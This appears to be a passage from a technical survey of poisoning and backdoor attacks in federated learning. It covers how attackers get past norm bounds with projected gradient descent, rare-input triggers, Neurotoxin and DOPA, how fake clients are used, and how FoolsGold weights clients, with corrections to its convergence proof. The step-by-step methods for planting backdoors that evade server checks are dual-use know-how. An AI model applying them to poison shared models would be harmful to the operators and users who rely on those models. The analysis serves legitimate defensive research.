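An attacker who ignores the norm bound during training and lets the server clip the update may lose the backdoor. Ignoring the averaging with other clients, suppose a model has two parameters and the backdoor works once the first has risen by 2.5, whatever happens to the second. Training without the bound produces a change of (3, 4), which has length 5. Clipping it to a bound of 3 gives (1.8, 2.4), so the backdoor fails. A change of (2.5, 1.6) would have worked and stayed within the bound, since its length is just under 3.

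Sun and colleagues' attacker looked for such changes with a method called projected gradient descent. Whenever the attacker's model w ends up further than a radius δ from the shared model wₜ, the attacker moves it back to that distance:

w ← wₜ + δ (w − wₜ) / ‖w − wₜ‖

Training then continues from the new point, so later steps can replace weight changes that the backdoor doesn't need with ones that it does. The attacker sets δ = M if it sends the result unchanged, or δ = M / γ if it boosts the result by γ, as the paper's attacker did.

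In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) combined the method with a different kind of backdoor and got past a norm bound of 2. Their CIFAR-10 test started from a model with 78% accuracy and had 200 clients with non-IID data, ten of whom took part in each round. One attacker took part in every tenth round, so it sent about 1% of all updates.

Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the attack. In the first, the attacker ran the normal training code on poisoned data. In the second, it used projected gradient descent with a radius of 2, equal to the server's bound. In the third, it used a radius of 0.1 and then boosted the update. With ten equally weighted clients, the boost factor would be 10 and the boosted update would have length 1, well within the bound. They report that the second and third versions, with carefully tuned radii, got past every defence they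 tried, including clipping and Multi-Krum. The first version also succeeded against clipping, but more slowly because the server shortened its updates.

### Rare inputs

The backdoors in these tests used what Wang and colleagues call edge cases, inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that rarely occur in the training data. For CIFAR-10, they collected 245 photographs of Southwest Airlines planes and labelled them as trucks. For EMNIST, they took images of the digit 7 from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records and labelled them as 1. For Sentiment140, they labelled positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

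The EMNIST test is fairly directly comparable to Sun and colleagues' experiment, since it had the same number of clients, round size and aim of making 7s read as 1s. Wang and colleagues report that their attack still succeeded, even though the attacker faced a tighter bound, 2 instead of 3, and took part in only one round in ten instead of every round. The outcomes probably differ mainly because honest clients in Sun and colleagues' setup could hold correctly labelled copies of the targeted images, whereas no honest client had the Swedish 7s. Wang and colleagues also started from a model that was already 88% accurate, which may also have contributed.

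Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving some of the rare images to honest clients with the correct labels. The attack weakened on all five tasks as the honest clients' share of these images grew, but it was still relatively strong when they held half. The attack was also weak when the attacker's own data contained too few rare images, and on some tasks when it contained only rare images, so the attacker mixed them with ordinary ones.

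Wang and colleagues also derived a limit on how much a model must change to hold a backdoor. Their proof relies on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Suppose an alteration of size at most ε is enough to make the model misclassify each of N chosen inputs. Then there is a change to the weights of one layer, of size at most

ε √N / ρ,

that makes the model misclassify the same inputs without any alteration and leaves its output on all other training inputs as it was. The number ρ measures how distinct the inputs look to that layer, and it is small when some of them look nearly alike. With ε = 0.1, N = 100 and ρ = 1, a change of size 1 is enough.

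Under the formula, five times as many inputs raise the limit by a factor of about 2.2, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a backdoor covering 50 people is harder to insert than one covering 10. The formula also suggests that a norm bound will work poorly on any model that is vulnerable to adversarial examples, as most neural networks are. But the proof assumes a layer with at least as many units as there are training inputs, which is rare in practice. The proof also shows only that small backdoors can exist, and an attacker must still find one by training.

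In the CIFAR-10 test, adding enough noise could stop the backdoor, but overall accuracy fell, and accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes fell further. The noise suppressed what the model had learned about rare inputs, whether it came from an attacker or an honest client.

### Rarely updated parameters

An attacker can also target parameters that honest clients seldom change, even if its trigger is a common phrase. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack based on the observation that a small number of parameters account for most of the length of a typical honest update. An attacker's changes to those parameters are likely to disappear in later rounds, while changes elsewhere tend to last.

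The attacker takes the combined update from the previous round and marks the k% of parameters that changed most, with k around 1. It then trains on its backdoor data but sets the gradient to zero for the marked parameters at every step. Suppose the last combined update for four parameters was (0.9, 0.02, −0.7, 0.01). An attacker that avoids the first and third would use the full norm bound on the second and fourth, where honest clients are unlikely to reverse its changes.

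The server clipped updates in every experiment, using the smallest bound that did not harm ordinary training. Despite this, even the attack without Neurotoxin's modification reached 100% success on all the triggers tested after the attacker had participated in 40 rounds. Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in how long a backdoor lasts once the attacker leaves, so they measured its lifespan, the number of rounds until the success rate falls below 50%.

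The main task was next-word prediction on Reddit posts, with 8,000 devices, ten of which took part in each round. The backdoor made the model complete phrases about groups of people with insults. With a three-word trigger, the backdoor's lifespan was 78 rounds for the ordinary attack and 123 for Neurotoxin. With a single common word as the trigger, the lifespans were 32 and 122 rounds. Common words are difficult triggers because honest clients keep using them, which retrains the parameters that represent them.

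A language model represents each word by a vector of parameters called its embedding, and training changes that vector mainly when the word appears in a client's text. Honest clients' updates therefore have little effect on the embeddings of rare words. Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, placed backdoors in these embeddings for this reason.

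When the server added a small amount of noise after clipping, Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted 41 rounds instead of 70, and the ordinary attack's lasted 13 instead of 17. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise affects Neurotoxin more because it targets parameters that honest updates barely change, whereas the ordinary attack already has to withstand those updates. Noise reaches all parameters equally, so it complements clipping better here than a tighter bound would, but Neurotoxin's backdoor still lasted about three times as long as the ordinary one.

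### Small moves over many rounds

The influence limit of ηM / m applies to one round, and an attacker who returns can add to its earlier work. How far it gets depends on how much of the backdoor survives between visits. Suppose each visit adds a movement s towards the backdoor, and honest training leaves a fraction a of the accumulated movement in place by the next visit. After n visits, the total is

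s (1 − aⁿ) / (1 − a),

which approaches s / (1 − a).

With M = 2, a server learning rate of 1 and ten equally weighted clients, s, the attacker's maximum movement per visit, is 0.2. If the backdoor needs a total movement of 1 and 90% survives between visits, the attacker succeeds on its seventh visit. If only 50% survives, the total never exceeds 0.4. Halving the bound halves the maximum total in both cases. A bound that stops a backdoor on common inputs may only delay one on rare inputs, where more of the movement survives. Real training is less regular, but the calculation shows why the choice of inputs matters so much to an attacker limited to small updates.

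Wang and colleagues varied how often the attacker took part, from every round down to one round in a hundred. In a separate test, the server chose clients at random, and attackers made up between 0.5% and 5% of them. Less frequent participation slowed the attack, but even at very low frequencies the backdoor gradually entered the model if training ran long enough. They explain in the same way why ordinary poisoned training succeeded against clipping. The server limited the size of each update, but the attacker could still insert the backdoor a little at a time.

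A model trained for a short, fixed period is therefore safer than one trained continuously. An operator cannot fully compensate for continuous training by tightening the bound, because honest clients also need to accumulate progress over many rounds.

### A new allowance for every identity

An attacker with many identities doesn't have to wait. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) presents an untargeted attack that uses entirely fake clients, with no device user or data behind them.

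The attacker picks a base model w′ with poor accuracy. A randomly initialised model will do, since its accuracy is close to guessing, as *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) explains. In every round, each fake client sends an update that points from the current shared model towards the base model, multiplied by a large number λ:

Δ = λ (w′ − wₜ)

The attacker does no training and needs no knowledge of other clients' updates or of the defence. Clipping shortens each fake update to length M but leaves it pointing at w′. Cao and Gong found that the attack could still significantly reduce the shared model's accuracy when the server used norm clipping or classical robust rules.

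A simple balance shows how the damage depends on the number of fake clients. Suppose f of m equally weighted clients are fake and all pull towards w′ with length M. As the model moves away from its best position, honest clients increasingly agree on the way back. The movement stops when each honest client pulls back, on average, by

c = fM / (m − f).

With M = 3 and 1% fake clients, c is 0.03. This pull is tiny compared with honest updates, whose lengths reach about 2, so the model settles close to where it would without the attack. With 10% fake clients, c is 0.33, and with 25% it is 1.0, so a large part of the honest clients' updates goes toward counteracting the attack. If fake clients outnumber honest ones, honest updates cannot balance the attack, because the server clips them to M as well.

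Halving the bound from 3 to 1.5 achieves little if the attacker can double the number of fake clients at almost no cost.

### One client against a bound

Recent experiments have tested norm bounding much harder than the original handwriting study did. The attacker in *Hammer and Anvil* knows the aggregation rule, its parameters and every honest update before sending its own, but of these facts it uses only the bound, M, against norm bounding. It trains on a mixture of clean and backdoored data and rescales each update to length exactly M. A real attacker could estimate M, so the result depends less on the attacker's unusual knowledge than it might seem.

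The main test used CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 image classifier and 20 clients with IID data. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Defence | Malicious clients out of 20 | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.62% | 83.02% |
| None | 8 | 99.99% | 84.64% |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 90.49% | 87.93% |
| Norm bounding | 8 | 99.97% | 86.30% |

In *Hammer and Anvil*, a single malicious client defeated the norm bound, and main-task accuracy was no lower than without a defence. One client is enough, according to the paper, at any threshold that leaves the model usable. The results table gives only limited support for this claim, because it has just one row for norm bounding and does not state the threshold.

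The proposed remedy, HA, adds a second step after aggregation. In this step, called Clipped-Super-Fine-Tuning (CSFT), the server fine-tunes the shared model on a small clean dataset with a special learning-rate schedule and clipped gradients. Fine-tuning alone removes weak backdoors, but an attacker can defeat it by making the backdoor stronger. A bound or filter on client updates is meant to prevent this, so that any backdoor weak enough to pass is also weak enough for fine-tuning to remove.

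Pairing fine-tuning with norm bounding helped only partly. It raised the number of malicious clients needed from one to four, and with four the backdoor worked 67.86% of the time and main-task accuracy was 83.50%. Three other versions, which paired fine-tuning with FLAME, Krum or a filter called Multi-Metrics, withstood eight malicious clients, with backdoor success rates between 14% and 36%, but their main-task accuracy was lower, between 75% and 80%. All versions need clean data on the server, so a server that holds no data could not use the method. The experiments used 2,000 images, 4% of the training set.

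*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumed a far more limited attacker, which controlled one client out of 100, knew nothing about the defence and could attack only during the first 50 rounds. The server picked ten clients at random in each round, so the attacker would take part in five of those rounds on average.

DOPA compensates by improving the trigger, a 5 × 5 pixel patch in the corner of an image. The attacker makes several copies of the shared model and trains each on a different part of its data with a different learning rate, to imitate the variety of other clients. It then adjusts the pixels until the patch pushes all the copies towards the chosen class, taking larger steps when the copies agree on the direction. After that, it trains on patched images and sends an update.

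The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 with mildly non-IID data, averaged over the ten rounds after the attack ended. A3FL is an earlier attack that also optimises its trigger.

| Attack | Malicious clients out of 100 | No defence | M = 1.0 | M = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 0.76% | 0.52% | 0.43% |
| Neurotoxin | 10 | 63.50% | 3.35% | 0.53% |
| A3FL | 1 | 99.20% | 99.24% | 23.69% |
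| A3FL | 5 | 100% | 100% | 79.36% |
| DOPA | 1 | 100% | 100% | 90.64% |

Clipping worked well against Neurotoxin, which changes where in the model the backdoor is stored but doesn't optimise its trigger. A bound of 1.0 reduced the attack's success rate with ten malicious clients from 63.50% to 3.35%. With one malicious client, the attack failed even without a defence because five rounds were too few. The same bound had no visible effect on DOPA or A3FL.

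DOPA's result at a bound of 0.1 is surprising because, with equal weights, one client could move the model by only 0.01 in a round and about 0.05 over five rounds. Another experiment by Qin and colleagues may explain this. They applied a DOPA trigger to a model that had never received a malicious update, and the model gave the attacker's chosen output 50.38% of the time. The trigger was already acting as an adversarial example, so the malicious updates only had to raise its success rate. This fits Wang and colleagues' formula, in which inputs that are nearly misclassified need only a small change to the model.

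About half of the 90.64% success rate might have occurred without the attacker's updates, so the figure does not measure how much of a backdoor got through the bound. Inspecting updates cannot prevent that half of the success. Qin and colleagues used a single random seed for all the attacks, so small differences in the table mean little. They also started with a trained model, so their results do not show whether a server could train one from scratch under a bound of 0.1.

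### How many clients an attacker can control

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argue that research on poisoning has assumed far more compromised clients than an attacker could realistically obtain. In a service with a million users, for example, compromising 1% of clients means compromising 10,000 devices. They argue that simple defences such as norm bounding are enough against realistic numbers of compromised clients.

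This argument applies to *Hammer and Anvil*. With 20 clients, a single compromised client is 5% of the total, and the largest attack tested involves 40%. Those shares are implausible for a keyboard app but not for a group of 20 hospitals, so the experiment is good evidence about small federations but weak evidence about large ones.

The other backdoor studies are harder to dismiss on these grounds. Zhang and colleagues assume, citing Shejwalkar and colleagues, that an attacker controls less than 1% of devices, and they treat norm clipping as a strong defence for the same reason. Wang and colleagues' attacks worked with 0.5 to 1% of clients, and Qin and colleagues' attacker controlled 1% of clients.

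Zhang and colleagues describe the Neurotoxin attacker as poisoning between 0.2% and 1% of the system, meaning its share of all updates over the whole of training. But the attacker sent one of the ten updates in every round it joined, and those rounds seem to have been consecutive. If the server chose devices at random, an attacker would need about 800 of the 8,000 devices to average one per round. A larger, more realistic test had 100 devices per round, one of them malicious during 150 rounds. This corresponds to controlling about 1% of devices for that period and sending 1 in 2,000 of all updates. Neurotoxin's lifespan in that test was 154 rounds, compared with 56 for the ordinary attack.

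A difference in attacker share therefore explains only part of the dispute, because the two sides also study attacks with different goals. As Zhang and colleagues point out, Shejwalkar and colleagues mainly consider untargeted attacks, which have to make the model worse on inputs that many honest clients hold. A 1% minority limited to updates of length M has little chance of doing this, as the balance calculation for fake clients illustrates. The same 1% can be enough to plant a backdoor on rare inputs, because honest clients' updates do almost nothing to counteract it. The same norm bound can therefore be adequate against an untargeted attack but inadequate against a backdoor, even with the same number of attackers.

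At some point, the attacker's share of devices does determine whether a backdoor succeeds. The ordinary attack in the Reddit experiment needed 40 poisoned updates to reach full success on every trigger. In a training run with 22,000 updates, an attacker with 0.2% of randomly chosen devices would expect to send 44, while one with 0.01% would expect to send about two. These experiments give no evidence that two would be enough under a working norm bound, though DOPA shows that an optimised trigger can reduce the number needed to about five.

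For untargeted attacks, the disagreement is about how many clients an attacker can control. Cao and Gong accept that compromising a large fraction of genuine clients is unrealistic in systems with millions of them, but they argue that an attacker can register fake ones. Whether 10% is a realistic share then depends on how hard it is to create an account, which a norm bound does not affect. But fake clients that all pull the global model towards the same base model send updates in the same direction, so a server that compares directions has a good chance of detecting them.

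## How FoolsGold weights clients by similarity

In each round, FoolsGold gives every client a weight between 0 and 1, and the server multiplies the client's update by that weight before adding it to the shared model. The weight depends on how closely the client's updates so far resemble those of the one client most like it. Fung and colleagues assume that sybils pursuing one goal send updates that are more alike than those of honest clients with different data. For example, ten sybils that all train on 1s labelled as 7 pull the model in the same direction, while ten phone owners who type different messages pull it in different directions.

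Krum makes the opposite assumption, that the updates closest together are the most trustworthy. In the earlier example of ten perpendicular honest updates and two identical sybil updates, Multi-Krum favoured the sybils, whereas FoolsGold would give each sybil weight 0 and each honest client weight 1.

The premise also explains how FoolsGold can work without an honest majority. A server can't tell from the vectors alone which of two clusters is honest, so FoolsGold assumes that the tighter cluster is dishonest. If five honest clients and five sybils form equally tight clusters, the assumption doesn't help, and all ten clients get the same weight.

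A lone attacker usually keeps its full weight because no other client sends closely similar updates. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining FoolsGold with a defence that can stop a small, known number of attackers.

### Adding up each client's updates

Near-copies are harder to find because clients train on small random batches. Two clones usually send different updates, and two honest clients can send similar ones by chance. Clones would send identical updates if every client trained on its whole dataset in each round. Sybils can also make their updates noisier by using smaller batches than the server asked for.

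FoolsGold therefore compares update histories instead of single updates. After T rounds, client i's history is

Hᵢ = Σₜ Δᵢ,ₜ, summed over rounds 1 to T.

Suppose each update from two clones consists of a shared part of length 1, which points towards the attacker's goal, and random noise of length 3. In a model with many parameters, independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. The shared part of the history grows in proportion to T, but the noise grows only in proportion to √T, so the cosine similarity between the two histories is about

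T² / (T² + 9T) = T / (T + 9).

The similarity between the clones' accumulated updates is 0.10 after one round, 0.50 after nine and 0.95 after 171. A server that compared only the current round's updates would measure a similarity of about 0.10 every time and would probably never detect the clones.

The sum of a client's past updates does not discount old ones, and updates with larger norms contribute more to it. If honest updates shrink as training converges, the early rounds can dominate a client's history for a long time. The parts that honest clients' updates have in common also accumulate, so the histories of two clients with similar data become more alike over time, at least while the model is still moving towards parameters that fit both clients' data.

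### Choosing which parameters to compare

A sybil could hide its similarity to other sybils by changing parameters that have no effect on the model's predictions. FoolsGold is therefore designed to compare clients only on the parameters that the model needs, called indicative features. Fung and colleagues divide these into parameters that an attack must change and parameters that it can leave alone.

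FoolsGold finds the most important features by looking at the size of the parameters in the shared model's output layer. In a single-layer digit classifier, each parameter links one pixel to one digit, and a parameter far from zero has a strong effect on the prediction. Pixels in the corners of MNIST images are almost always black, so honest training barely changes the parameters attached to them.

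The server can use these sizes for hard weighting, which drops every parameter below a threshold, or soft weighting, which counts every parameter in proportion to its size. In both cases, the server normalises the sizes across classes so that a class with large parameters does not dominate the comparison.

Fung and colleagues do not write out the weighted cosine similarity, but the usual formula, with importance sₚ for parameter p, is

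cᵢⱼ = Σₚ sₚ Hᵢₚ Hⱼₚ / √(Σₚ sₚ Hᵢₚ² · Σₚ sₚ Hⱼₚ²).

Suppose a model has three parameters, and only the first matters to the attack, while the other two belong to background pixels. Two sybils with histories (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.10. Hard weighting drops the last two parameters, which raises the similarity to 1. Soft weighting with importances of 1, 0.01 and 0.01 raises it to 0.92. Without this weighting, sybils could make their updates look dissimilar by changing irrelevant parameters, without weakening the attack. They could even choose changes that cancel out when the server adds the updates.

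If the threshold for hard weighting leaves too few parameters, honest clients start to look alike as well. Soft weighting needs no threshold. Both methods depend on the current model, so they probably help little in the first rounds of training from scratch, before parameter sizes reflect the data.

In deep networks, FoolsGold compares client updates only in the output layer. Fung and colleagues leave out the inner layers because the parameters there do not map directly to the model's output. In VGGNet11, one of their two face-recognition models, this excludes most of the 128 million parameters.

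### Finding each client's closest match

The server computes the similarity of every pair of clients and records each client's maximum:

vᵢ = maxⱼ cᵢⱼ, over all clients j other than i.

Cosine similarity suits this purpose better than distance because it ignores length, which sybils can easily change and which varies among honest clients anyway.

FoolsGold uses each client's maximum similarity to any other client, so a large number of honest clients can't mask a pair of sybils. Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 with each other and 0 with each of 100 honest clients. Each sybil's average similarity would be about 0.009, which looks harmless, but its maximum would be 0.95. Adding another sybil can raise the existing sybils' maximums but never lower them.

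Using the maximum similarity can penalize honest clients, though, because resembling just one other client is enough to look suspicious. This becomes more likely as more clients take part. The number of pairs to compare also grows, from 1,225 with 50 clients to about 50 million with 10,000.

### Pardoning honest clients

An honest client may resemble the sybils because it holds data related to the attack. In the attack that labels 1s as 7s, the sybils' updates raise the model's output for 7 on images of 1s. A client with genuine 7s also raises the output for 7, and images of the two digits share some pixels.

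Pardoning lowers an honest client's similarity score when the client it resembles is more suspicious than itself. For each pair in which vⱼ > vᵢ, the server adjusts client i's score:

cᵢⱼ ← cᵢⱼ · vᵢ / vⱼ

(The 2018 preprint has a misprint here and compares vᵢ with itself. The later paper has the correct condition.)

If an honest client has a similarity of 0.5 with a sybil whose maximum similarity is 0.95, pardoning lowers the honest client's score to 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.95 = 0.26. The sybil's score for the same pair stays at 0.5, and its score with its fellow sybil stays at 0.95. Assuming that the least suspicious client has a raw weight of 1, the honest client keeps its full weight after the later steps, whereas it would lose half without pardoning.

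Pardoning does not help two honest clients that resemble each other more than either resembles any other client. Both have the same maximum similarity, so neither is treated as more suspicious than the other. This might happen with two hospitals in the same city.

Pardoning can also help an attacker, because the server applies it without knowing which clients are honest. Suppose most sybils have a maximum similarity of 0.95, but one sends slightly different updates and has a maximum of 0.7. Pardoning lowers that sybil's maximum to 0.52 and raises its final weight from 0 to 0.44.

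### Turning similarity into a weight

The server turns similarity into a raw weight by subtracting the client's largest remaining score from 1:

αᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ cᵢⱼ

It then divides every raw weight by the largest one, so that at least one client has weight 1:

αᵢ ← αᵢ / maxⱼ αⱼ

Fung and colleagues justify this rescaling by assuming that at least one client is honest. Rescaling keeps FoolsGold from penalising everyone when there is no attack. If ten honest clients with overlapping data all have a maximum similarity of 0.7, their raw weights are all 0.3. The next step would reduce these weights to 0 and stop training, but rescaling gives all ten clients full weight.

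This protection works only if honest clients are about equally similar to one another. Suppose nine clients have a maximum similarity of 0.7, and the tenth has unusual data and a maximum of 0.2. Pardoning lowers the tenth client's maximum to 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.06. Its raw weight of 0.94 is now the largest, so rescaling divides every weight by 0.94 and gives the other nine 0.3 / 0.94 = 0.32 each. The next step reduces those nine weights to 0, so the server would train on the tenth client alone.

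### The logit step

Random batches keep the similarity between sybils below 1, so each sybil still has a small positive weight after rescaling. An attacker could compensate by adding more sybils. If each had a weight of 0.05, 990 sybils would have as much influence as about 50 honest clients with full weight.

FoolsGold removes these remainders with a logit function, which stretches differences near 0 and 1:

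αᵢ ← κ (ln(αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ)) + 0.5)

The confidence parameter κ scales the result, and Fung and colleagues set it to 1 in all their experiments. A weight of 0.5 then stays at 0.5, low weights become negative, and high weights rise above 1. The server clips them to between 0 and 1, so near-copies get exactly 0, and honest clients with a low but positive similarity get their full weight back. When Fung and colleagues removed the logit step, an attack with 990 sybils succeeded.

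Rescaling always gives at least one client a weight of exactly 1, which makes the formula divide by zero. The logarithm tends to infinity as the weight approaches 1, and clipping brings the result back to 1, but software has to handle this case separately.

### Adding the weighted updates

The server finally multiplies each update by its weight and adds the results to the model:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σᵢ αᵢ Δᵢ

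The server computes the weights from the whole history of updates but applies them to the current ones. These weights also replace the example counts that FedAvg uses, so a sybil gains nothing by claiming a large dataset.

This formula sums the weighted updates rather than averaging them. Ten honest clients with full weight therefore move the model by ten times their average update, and the local learning rate has to be low enough to allow for that. To get an average, the server could divide by the sum of the weights. Dividing by the number of clients would slow training in a large attack. With ten honest clients and 990 sybils, the model would move at a hundredth of its normal speed even if the weights were perfect.

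### A worked example

In an example with κ = 1, two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest client has similarities of 0.10 and 0.05 to them. The honest client's maximum similarity is 0.10, so pardoning multiplies its two similarities by 0.10 / 0.95, which reduces them to about 0.011 and 0.005.

| | Sybil 1 | Sybil 2 | Honest client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest similarity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
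| After pardoning | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.011 |
| Raw weight | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.989 |
| After rescaling | 0.051 | 0.051 | 1 |
| After the logit step | −2.43 | −2.43 | infinite |
| Final weight | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the honest client's update changes the shared model. Under FedAvg with equal weights, the sybils would have had two thirds of the total weight. If the server had stopped after rescaling, the attacker could have matched the honest client's weight with about 20 sybils.

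### How similar is too similar

The example is an easy one, because its similarities lie far from the values at which the outcome changes. To find those values, let s be a client's largest similarity after pardoning, and suppose the largest raw weight is 1, so that rescaling changes nothing. With κ = 1, the client's weight before clipping is

ln((1 − s) / s) + 0.5.

This is zero or less when (1 − s) / s ≤ e⁻⁰·⁵, or s ≥ 1 / (1 + e⁻⁰·⁵) ≈ 0.62, so a client with a similarity above that has no influence. It is at least 1 when (1 − s) / s ≥ e⁰·⁵, or s ≤ 1 / (1 + e⁰·⁵) ≈ 0.38, so a client with a similarity below that has full influence. Between these cut-offs the weight falls almost in a straight line, from 0.91 at a similarity of 0.40 to 0.50 at 0.50 and 0.09 at 0.60.

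The two noisy clones, whose similarity after T rounds is T / (T + 9), therefore get full weight in the first five rounds and none from the fifteenth. The attacker has some influence in between, though honest clients may undo it later.

Pardoning raises the similarity cut-offs for a client whose closest match has a higher maximum similarity than the client does. If the match's maximum is 0.95 and the client's is v, pardoning lowers the client's score from v to v² / 0.95. The client then keeps its full weight if v is at most about 0.60 and loses all of it if v is about 0.77 or higher.

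The cut-offs also rise when all clients are fairly similar. If the largest raw weight is m, a client gets weight 0 when s ≥ 1 − 0.38m and full weight when s ≤ 1 − 0.62m. For m = 0.6, the cut-offs are about 0.77 and 0.63. A server therefore can't label a client as a sybil from its similarity alone, because the same similarity can give a client full weight in one group and zero weight in another.

### What the method assumes

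Unlike Multi-Krum, FoolsGold doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers. It does rely on the threat model set out earlier, in which the server sees each client's update separately and every class has at least one honest client with clean data. That client also has to keep its weight, or the model will not learn the class. FoolsGold needs three more things:

- Training must proceed in synchronous rounds, so that all clients start from the same version of the model. If some updates arrived late, two clones might look different only because they had trained from different versions.
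- Clients must keep their identities. Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold for sybils that stay in the system, which they call remainers. Sybils that leave and rejoin under new names, which they call churners, start with empty histories. In the example with noisy clones, that would return their similarity to 0.10 and give them full weight again.
- Another defence must deal with oversized updates. FoolsGold ignores length when it compares clients, and a client with weight 1 can send an update of any size.

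The last assumption matters for detection as well as for damage. Suppose two sybils have identical histories of length 10, and each adds one update of length 100 in a random direction. The similarity between their histories falls from 1 to about 0.01, because the long updates now dominate both sums. An attacker who can send updates of any length can therefore erase the evidence FoolsGold has collected by sending two large updates, though these are conspicuous.

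Clients may add noise to their updates for privacy, since this doesn't change how the server combines the updates. Fung and colleagues assume that sybils don't add noise.

### The convergence argument

Fung and colleagues argue in an appendix to their 2018 preprint, and again in their later paper, that training with FoolsGold converges at a rate of O(1/T²), so that after T rounds the remaining error would be at most a constant divided by T². Their argument assumes that the sybils' weights tend to 0 and the honest clients' weights tend to 1. The server is then in effect training on honest data alone, and the usual results for stochastic gradient descent apply.

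That last step is reasonable, but it leaves the two assumptions about the weights to do all the work of showing that FoolsGold is secure. To support them, Fung and colleagues define a client's ideal gradient as the total change that would take the starting model to the model that best fits the client's data. All sybils have the same goal and so the same ideal gradient. Each sybil's history approaches this vector, apart from an error that honest clients cause, until the similarity between sybils passes a threshold and their weights fall to 0. (The appendix has the similarity "below" this threshold, but it must mean above, since a higher similarity lowers the weight.)

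If the sybils have no weight, the model never reaches their goal, so they keep sending updates towards it and their histories keep growing instead of approaching a fixed vector. This growth doesn't matter for clones, because cosine similarity ignores length. Two clones with the same data and the same shared model send the same update on average, so the shared part of their histories eventually outweighs the noise. But the threat model also lets sybils send any vector, and this argument does not cover sybils that deliberately send different ones.

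In the appendix, Fung and colleagues assume that no two honest clients have ideal gradients that are too similar. FoolsGold rests on the same premise, so the appendix does not independently support it. With IID data, honest clients have almost the same ideal gradient, with cosine similarity close to 1, so the argument gives no guarantee. It also leaves out rescaling, which could restore the weights of honest clients that are all equally similar.

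A calculation partly supports the premise. If honest clients have weight 1 and sybils have weight 0, the honest histories add up to the model's total movement since training began. Suppose there are ten honest histories of length 5 and the model has moved by 10. Ten histories pointing the same way would have moved it by 50, so these must largely cancel, and their average pairwise cosine similarity is about −0.07. Once the model settles, any further growth in the histories must also cancel, so honest clients become less alike on average. This can happen even with IID data, where the growth comes from random noise.

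The calculation starts from the right weights, so it shows only that FoolsGold could keep them, not that it would reach them from other starting weights. It also uses the average similarity, whereas FoolsGold uses each client's maximum. Two clients with nearly the same data can have a high similarity even when the average over all pairs is negative.

### Two versions of κ

Fung and colleagues suggest setting κ based on how client data is distributed. According to the appendix, for any κ, sybils get weight 0 above a similarity of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5κ)), and honest clients get full weight below 1 / (1 + e^(0.5κ)). These cut-offs match the algorithm's logit formula only when κ = 1.

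In the algorithm's formula, κ multiplies the whole bracket, so it does not change where the bracket equals zero. The upper cut-off therefore stays at 0.62 for every positive κ, and only the lower cut-off changes.

| κ | Weight 0 above (algorithm) | Full weight below (algorithm) | Weight 0 above (appendix) | Full weight below (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
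| 2 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The appendix's cut-offs would follow from a different formula, ln(α / (1 − α)) / κ + 0.5. Raising κ from 1 to 2 narrows the range of partial weights in the algorithm but widens it in the appendix. An operator who used the appendix to choose κ = 2, intending to reduce the weight of clients with a similarity of 0.45, would give them full weight by running the algorithm as printed. The published experiments are not affected, since they all used κ = 1.

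### The claimed rate

The O(1/T²) rate is also wrong as a general result. Fung and colleagues take it from *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming* (Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues, 2009) and say it holds for a constant learning rate. But for a constant learning rate on convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one, Nemirovski and colleagues derive an error of O(1/√T) for the average of the models produced during training. They add that, without further assumptions, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

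Their faster convergence rate, O(1/T), requires a smooth, strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards at least as much as some fixed quadratic function) and a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Ignoring constants, 10,000 rounds would reduce the error to 0.01 at a rate of 1/√T, to 0.0001 at 1/T, and to 0.00000001 at the rate in the appendix.

Even with strong convexity, a constant learning rate does not normally bring the error down to zero. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) proves an upper bound on the expected error that falls quickly at first, then levels off at a value proportional to the learning rate and the noise in the gradients. Halving the learning rate halves this value but takes about twice as many steps. Halving it each time progress stalls gives an overall rate of O(1/T).

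An exception applies when the noise disappears as training converges. *Fast Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent under a Strong Growth Condition* (2013) shows that a constant learning rate can then achieve O(1/T) on convex problems. On strongly convex problems, the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step, which is eventually faster than 1/T². But the condition requires every example's gradient to be zero at the same model. Honest clients with non-IID data usually have different best models, so the exception is least likely to apply where FoolsGold's premise is most plausible.

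Replacing O(1/T²) with the appropriate slower rate would fix this part of the appendix without changing the algorithm. The corrected rates would apply to the single-layer classifiers that Fung and colleagues trained, whose loss is convex, but not to their deep face-recognition models.

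## What the FoolsGold experiments measured

The convergence argument assumes that sybils lose their weight and honest clients keep theirs, so evidence for this has to come from experiments. Most of it comes from Fung and colleagues themselves, in their 2018 preprint and 2020 paper. They used four datasets that differ widely in size and number of features.

| Dataset | Content | Examples | Features | Classes | Model |
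|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 60,000 | 784 | 10 | single layer |
| VGGFace2 | photographs of faces | 7,380 | 150,528 | 10 | SqueezeNet1.1 or VGGNet11 |
| KDDCup99 | records of network traffic | 494,020 | 41 | 23 | single layer |
| Amazon | text of product reviews | 1,500 | 10,000 | 50 | single layer |

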